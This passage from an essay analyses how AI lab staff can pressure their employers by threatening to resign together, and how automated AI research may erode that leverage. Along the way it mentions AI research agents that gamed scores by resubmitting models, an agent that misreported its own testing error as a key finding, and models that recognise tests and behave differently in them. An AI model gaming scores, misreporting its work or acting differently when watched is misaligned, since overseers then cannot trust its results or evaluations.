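| Adams, 2025 | At least seven resigned | Days | Charges dropped |

As at Google, the size of the group explains little. The group with the highest share of staff waited longest for a concession, while a handful of officials won one from a president within days. The outcome depended more on how much the decision-maker would have to give up. All four successful groups made demands that the other side could grant without abandoning a central policy. The Czech union had listed 13 grievances, including poor training and overwork, but the government could end the dispute mainly with money.

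The successful groups also set a deadline, after which it would be too late to keep them. The nurses and doctors chose a date several weeks ahead, which left time for talks and for frightening reports from hospitals to reach ministers. In Washington, the president's own decision served as the deadline.

Signed notices made the threats in Finland and the Czech Republic more believable, because each person had already taken the first step and would leave unless something changed. The officials of 2004 and 2021 had less need for signed notices because there were few of them and the most senior could tell the president in person. A lab's researchers would probably need signatures, since a chief executive can't judge the resolve of 40 people she hardly knows.

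The clearest difference between the Adams case and the others is that in the others, employers could not quickly replace the people who threatened to leave. But being hard to replace was not enough in South Korea, where no one could train thousands of doctors in a year.

Finally, in the successful cases, the decision-maker would have been blamed for the consequences. Finnish ministers would have had to explain deaths in intensive care, and Bush and Trump would each have had to explain why their own appointees had left. Yoon, however, could blame the doctors, whom patients' groups also condemned. Six well-known cases are too few to establish which of these conditions matters most, and failed threats that ended quietly are harder to find than successful ones.

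### Where the comparison with AI labs fails

Hospitals and government departments can't stop working. If intensive care nurses leave, patients may die the same day, and a minister has to act. A lab that loses its training team will release its model late and anger its investors. That is expensive, but managers have time to hire, reorganise or call the staff's bluff, and outsiders might not notice. Lab staff could have leverage closer to that of nurses if they ran a service that hospitals or banks relied on, but they would then be threatening the public as well as their employer, and might lose the public's sympathy.

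The Finnish and Czech disputes were about pay, and critics said that even the Korean doctors were partly protecting their working conditions and future incomes. Everyone who signed for a pay rise could expect to gain from it, whereas a slower release may cost AI researchers money. Tehy could also compromise by spreading the pay rise it demanded over four years, but there may be no halfway point between letting an AI system run experiments unsupervised and forbidding it.

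The Justice Department's lawyers are a better comparison in this respect, because they risked their jobs over principle. But unlike AI researchers, they shared a professional code that required them not to mislead a court or approve something unlawful, so they could agree fairly quickly on when to refuse.

Competition is the biggest difference between these cases and AI labs. Most Finnish nurses expected to return to the same hospitals, and a Korean trainee who wanted to become a specialist had to finish training somewhere in the same national system. A frontier researcher can join a rival within weeks, and no lab can order her back to work as Finland's provincial authorities could have ordered nurses. But a lab that agrees to a delay also risks being overtaken by rivals, whereas the Finnish health service had no competitor that would overtake it if it paid nurses more.

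## What automated AI research does to the threat

Frontier labs are building AI systems that may soon do much of their researchers' work, whereas no government could train thousands of doctors in a year. If AI can take over from a researcher who leaves, the lab loses less, so L falls. That also lowers p × L, the largest demand that staff can win.

### A team whose tasks AI takes over

In the earlier example, ten people who left together delayed a model by 35 days at $10 million a day, so L was $350 million. If AI takes over half of their tasks, and the delay shrinks in proportion because colleagues can pick up the rest, the delay falls to 17.5 days and L to $175 million. If AI does nine-tenths of the tasks, they fall to 3.5 days and $35 million. If managers put the chance of departure at 0.5, the ten could originally have won up to 17.5 days of extra safety testing. They could win less than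 nine days with half their tasks automated, and less than two with nine-tenths automated.

But L could also rise if only the ten can do the remaining tasks and the AI systems run out of useful work without them. Their departure would still delay the model by 35 days, and each day would cost more because the lab gets more done in a day. If people were the only limit on its speed, the lab would work twice as fast with half the tasks automated and ten times as fast with nine-tenths automated. Computing power would also limit its speed, so the table assumes that the cost of a day rises only to $15 million in the first case and $30 million in the second.

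| Tasks done by AI | L if colleagues can take over the rest | L if only the team can do the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | $350 million | $350 million |
| Half | $175 million | $525 million |
| Nine-tenths | $35 million | $1.05 billion |
| All | 0 | 0 |

A team in the last column has three times its original leverage just before it loses everything.

The lab might need only two of the ten for the remaining tasks. Two people can agree on a joint threat far more easily than ten, but the lab can also pay each of them $50 million to stay, far less than a loss of $1.05 billion. Managers also choose which two to keep, and they may well prefer people who have never threatened to leave.

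Automation also affects how credible a threat to resign is. A researcher who expects AI to replace her within a year gives up less salary and influence by resigning now, so managers have more reason to believe her. But if other labs are also hiring fewer people, she has fewer places to go.

### Research that AI already does well

Experienced researchers are hard to replace partly because they are skilled at deciding which experiment to run next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill in models and people on eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The model or person designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote all the code. Each attempt could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the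 best human attempt at each task.

Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results doubled only about every 15 months, so newer models improved mostly by reaching a good answer sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no component new to the literature, either in those or in the experts' submissions.

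These results probably overstate how easily a lab could replace its own staff. The experts were new to the tasks, whereas a lab's own researchers remember which experiments have failed there. The tasks also had a fast, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never attempted the version with hidden scoring.

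AI has also made progress on safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around safety rules. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results. Their best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen.

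As a baseline, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, and the people were paid $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference. But the people had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

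In a further experiment, a weaker Claude model trained an early version of a stronger one for about 60 hours. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. A lab that can get this close to its released model's score without its safety staff would lose less if they left, at least in preventing failures it knows how to measure. It would still need somebody to supervise the agents, since 2.4% of their methods involved cheating, such as resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score by chance.

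### Work that still needs people

Models do worse on ordinary research jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tests them on work its own employees do, such as designing charts and planning research projects. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

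Someone still has to find and fix the model's errors, so a score of 82% doesn't mean that it replaces 82% of an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented this as a key finding about the models, and somebody who knew the subject had to notice the mistake. But the best score in that October round was 65%, so if the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose 17 points in less than a month. Epoch had also dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it acceptably and had begun doing part of it in Epoch's daily work.

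AI also struggles to make its own discoveries. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to find a training technique as good as one people had recently published, which the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

Research judgement is also hard to measure. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that *TASTE*, a test by Baig and colleagues (2026), scores a model's judgement against experts' preferences rather than the research's results, so a model could lose points for judging correctly when the experts are wrong.

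Together, the studies suggest that L is falling fastest for people whose work has a quick and clear measure of success. Labs still depend on those who choose the problems and notice when a result is wrong. These people, many of them senior, may for now resemble the team that only became more valuable.

### How soon the change may come

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects labs' remaining dependence on human researchers to end soon. All the forecasters in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human team without AI.

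A lab could pass that point and still lose a lot if its researchers left. Suppose it makes 100 units of progress a year with both people and AI, 70 with AI alone and 60 with the best people alone. It would keep the AI if it had to choose, but it can use both, and losing the people would cut its progress by 30 units a year. L reaches zero only when people add nothing to what the AI can do.

The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate by METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

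In the short run, the same estimate suggests that staff have more leverage. Anthropic still employs thousands of people, and if each day of work there now produces 1.7 times as much progress, each day of delay may cost more. At 1.7 times $10 million a day, a 35-day delay would cost $595 million instead of $350 million. If the forecast is right, though, that advantage might last only a year or so.

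### Using leverage before it goes

In early March 2026, just after the dispute over the Pentagon's terms, an outside observer argued that people who care about safety had at most twelve months of leverage left. If AI could already do 40% of a junior safety researcher's job, and that share kept rising quickly, safety staff might stop being scarce within 12 to 18 months. The observer also expected labs to go public and their shareholders to resent safety reviews that delayed profitable products.

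The proposed answer was to protect safety through arrangements that would last without the staff's support. For example, business customers could require safety certificates before using a model, and insurers could refuse to cover unsafe systems. A lab that neglected safety would then lose sales, whether or not its researchers objected.

One reader objected that automating safety research makes no difference if safety staff get their leverage only from star capabilities researchers. In that case, their influence would last until AI replaced the stars, and by then AI systems would be making the decisions anyway. Another reader doubted that safety work would still matter once AI could do such complex research. A third flatly rejected the idea that safety researchers have no leverage.

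The doubt about an in-between period looks weaker now, because by late 2026 AI agents could reduce known failures in models more cheaply than people but still did poorly at discovering new training techniques. The objection about star researchers is stronger. If it is right, the deadline depends on how soon AI can replace capabilities researchers.

The argument also conflicts with its author's view that safety research would be the hardest kind to automate, since models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. If that view is right, safety staff should be among the last researchers to lose their leverage, provided the lab wants their work done. The twelve-month deadline therefore seems to rest more on shareholder pressure than on automation. Anthropic did go public within that time, in November, but it is too early to know how its shareholders will affect safety.

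Even an uncertain deadline changes how staff should bargain. Suppose L is $350 million and halves every six months, p stays at 0.5, and a concession would cost the lab $100 million. Today the managers would expect to lose $175 million by refusing, so they should accept. In six months they would expect to lose $87.5 million, so they should refuse. The expected loss falls below $100 million after about five months, so managers can escape the threat by setting up a committee and prolonging the talks until then.

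If automated research reduces their leverage, staff may be unable to punish a lab that breaks a promise. Google removed its pledge on weapons, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Staff who expect to lose leverage should prefer changes that take effect immediately or that someone else can enforce, such as a law, a contract with customers or a right of access for an auditor. The conditional pledges proposed in 2026 would also have to open for signatures soon to pose much of a threat.

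Hollywood writers and actors provide a partial model. According to an essay in IPS Journal, they used strikes and collective bargaining to win rules on how studios could use scripts, voices and likenesses, rather than wait for Congress to deal with generative AI. They acted while the studios still needed them, and their unions remained in place to enforce the rules. Most lab researchers have no union that could enforce such rules.

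### Leverage that has already gone

Most technology workers began losing leverage years ago. JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, former technology workers who spent years organising unions, discuss this loss in Jacobin's *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026). Tan recalls that workers were once in such demand that they could leave a bad job, so companies gave them perks and a lot of discretion, and often lived up to their progressive values. The magazine's introduction attributes the loss especially to AI. Tan dates it to 2022, when higher interest rates made companies less willing to spend on staff and many executives turned against their employees' activism. Layoffs then fell heavily on AI ethics and content moderation teams, among others.

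Doctorow (2026), in a review of Tan and Redwine's book *Against Tech Oligarchy*, writes that "scarcity-based power only lasts until supply catches up with demand." In 2022 the extra supply was people looking for work. Frontier researchers have largely escaped this loss of power so far, but automated researchers would be another source of supply, and a lab could add them much faster than it can train people.

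Tan also thinks that many technology workers had less leverage than they believed. In Blanc (2026), *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?*, a longer version of the interview, he points out that much of their work goes into future products, so withholding it does not hurt present profits. Participation was high when technology staff at the New York Times went on strike on the day of the presidential election, but nothing major broke. A strike at a lab could well have little effect for the same reason, but this concern applies less to a mass resignation. Investors value frontier labs largely for their future models, and a permanent loss of researchers could delay several of them.

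Feliz Leon (2026), in *Can Tech Workers Take on the Oligarchs?*, recounts that Tan and Redwine were trying to organise a strike at Twitter in 2022 while Elon Musk was cutting its workforce. After the cuts, only one member of the organising committee was left. Tan and Redwine conclude that workers have to find out where their leverage lies by confronting managers over specific grievances, long before they have a recognised union. Waiting can also be risky at a lab, where automation may keep changing which people the company can't do without, so an indispensable team may lose its leverage within months.

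### Staff who can refuse

People who can refuse to work limit what a company's leaders can do, even if they never make a demand. Doctorow writes that scarce engineers had a great deal of control over products because they were hard to replace when they refused a project. Chief executives also held company-wide meetings where engineers could ask impertinent questions. Leaders who depend on their staff have to give them reasons, and may drop a plan that sounds indefensible in front of the whole company.

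A plan that needs fewer people is also less likely to meet resistance. If a seriously harmful project needs 50 people, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or alerting others, the chance that at least one will do so is about 92%. If AI does most of the work and the project needs only five people, the chance is about 23%. These figures assume that people decide independently, which they rarely do. One refusal may not stop the project, but it can warn others, much as Google's privacy staff learned about Dragonfly through a leak.

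AI systems sometimes refuse too. Opus 5.5 and another Claude model refused one of the eight tasks in Jaffe and Sherburn's study. But a company can retrain a model that refuses, or use a different one, which it can't do to an engineer. Copies of the same model also tend to respond alike, so 50 of them don't provide 50 separate chances of refusal. A model trained to refuse harmful orders from anyone, including its developer's executives, could replace some of the protection that staff refusals provide, though those executives would have to approve the training.

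Without a check such as the threat of collective resignation, leaders may become careless or worse. Doctorow (2024) blames the decline of large online platforms on the absence of checks on their leaders' worst impulses. The danger is greater at an AI lab, because a few executives could direct thousands of automated researchers without having to persuade anyone that the work was safe or legal.

Staff are an imperfect check on a lab. Nobody elects them, many own shares that lose value if the company slows down, and in November 2023 OpenAI's employees helped defeat a board whose job was to restrain the company. A law or an independent regulator would have a better claim to act for the public. But regulators need to know what is happening inside a lab, and much of what outsiders have learned came from employees. A lab that needs only 50 researchers has far fewer people who could inform regulators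 than one that needs 5,000.
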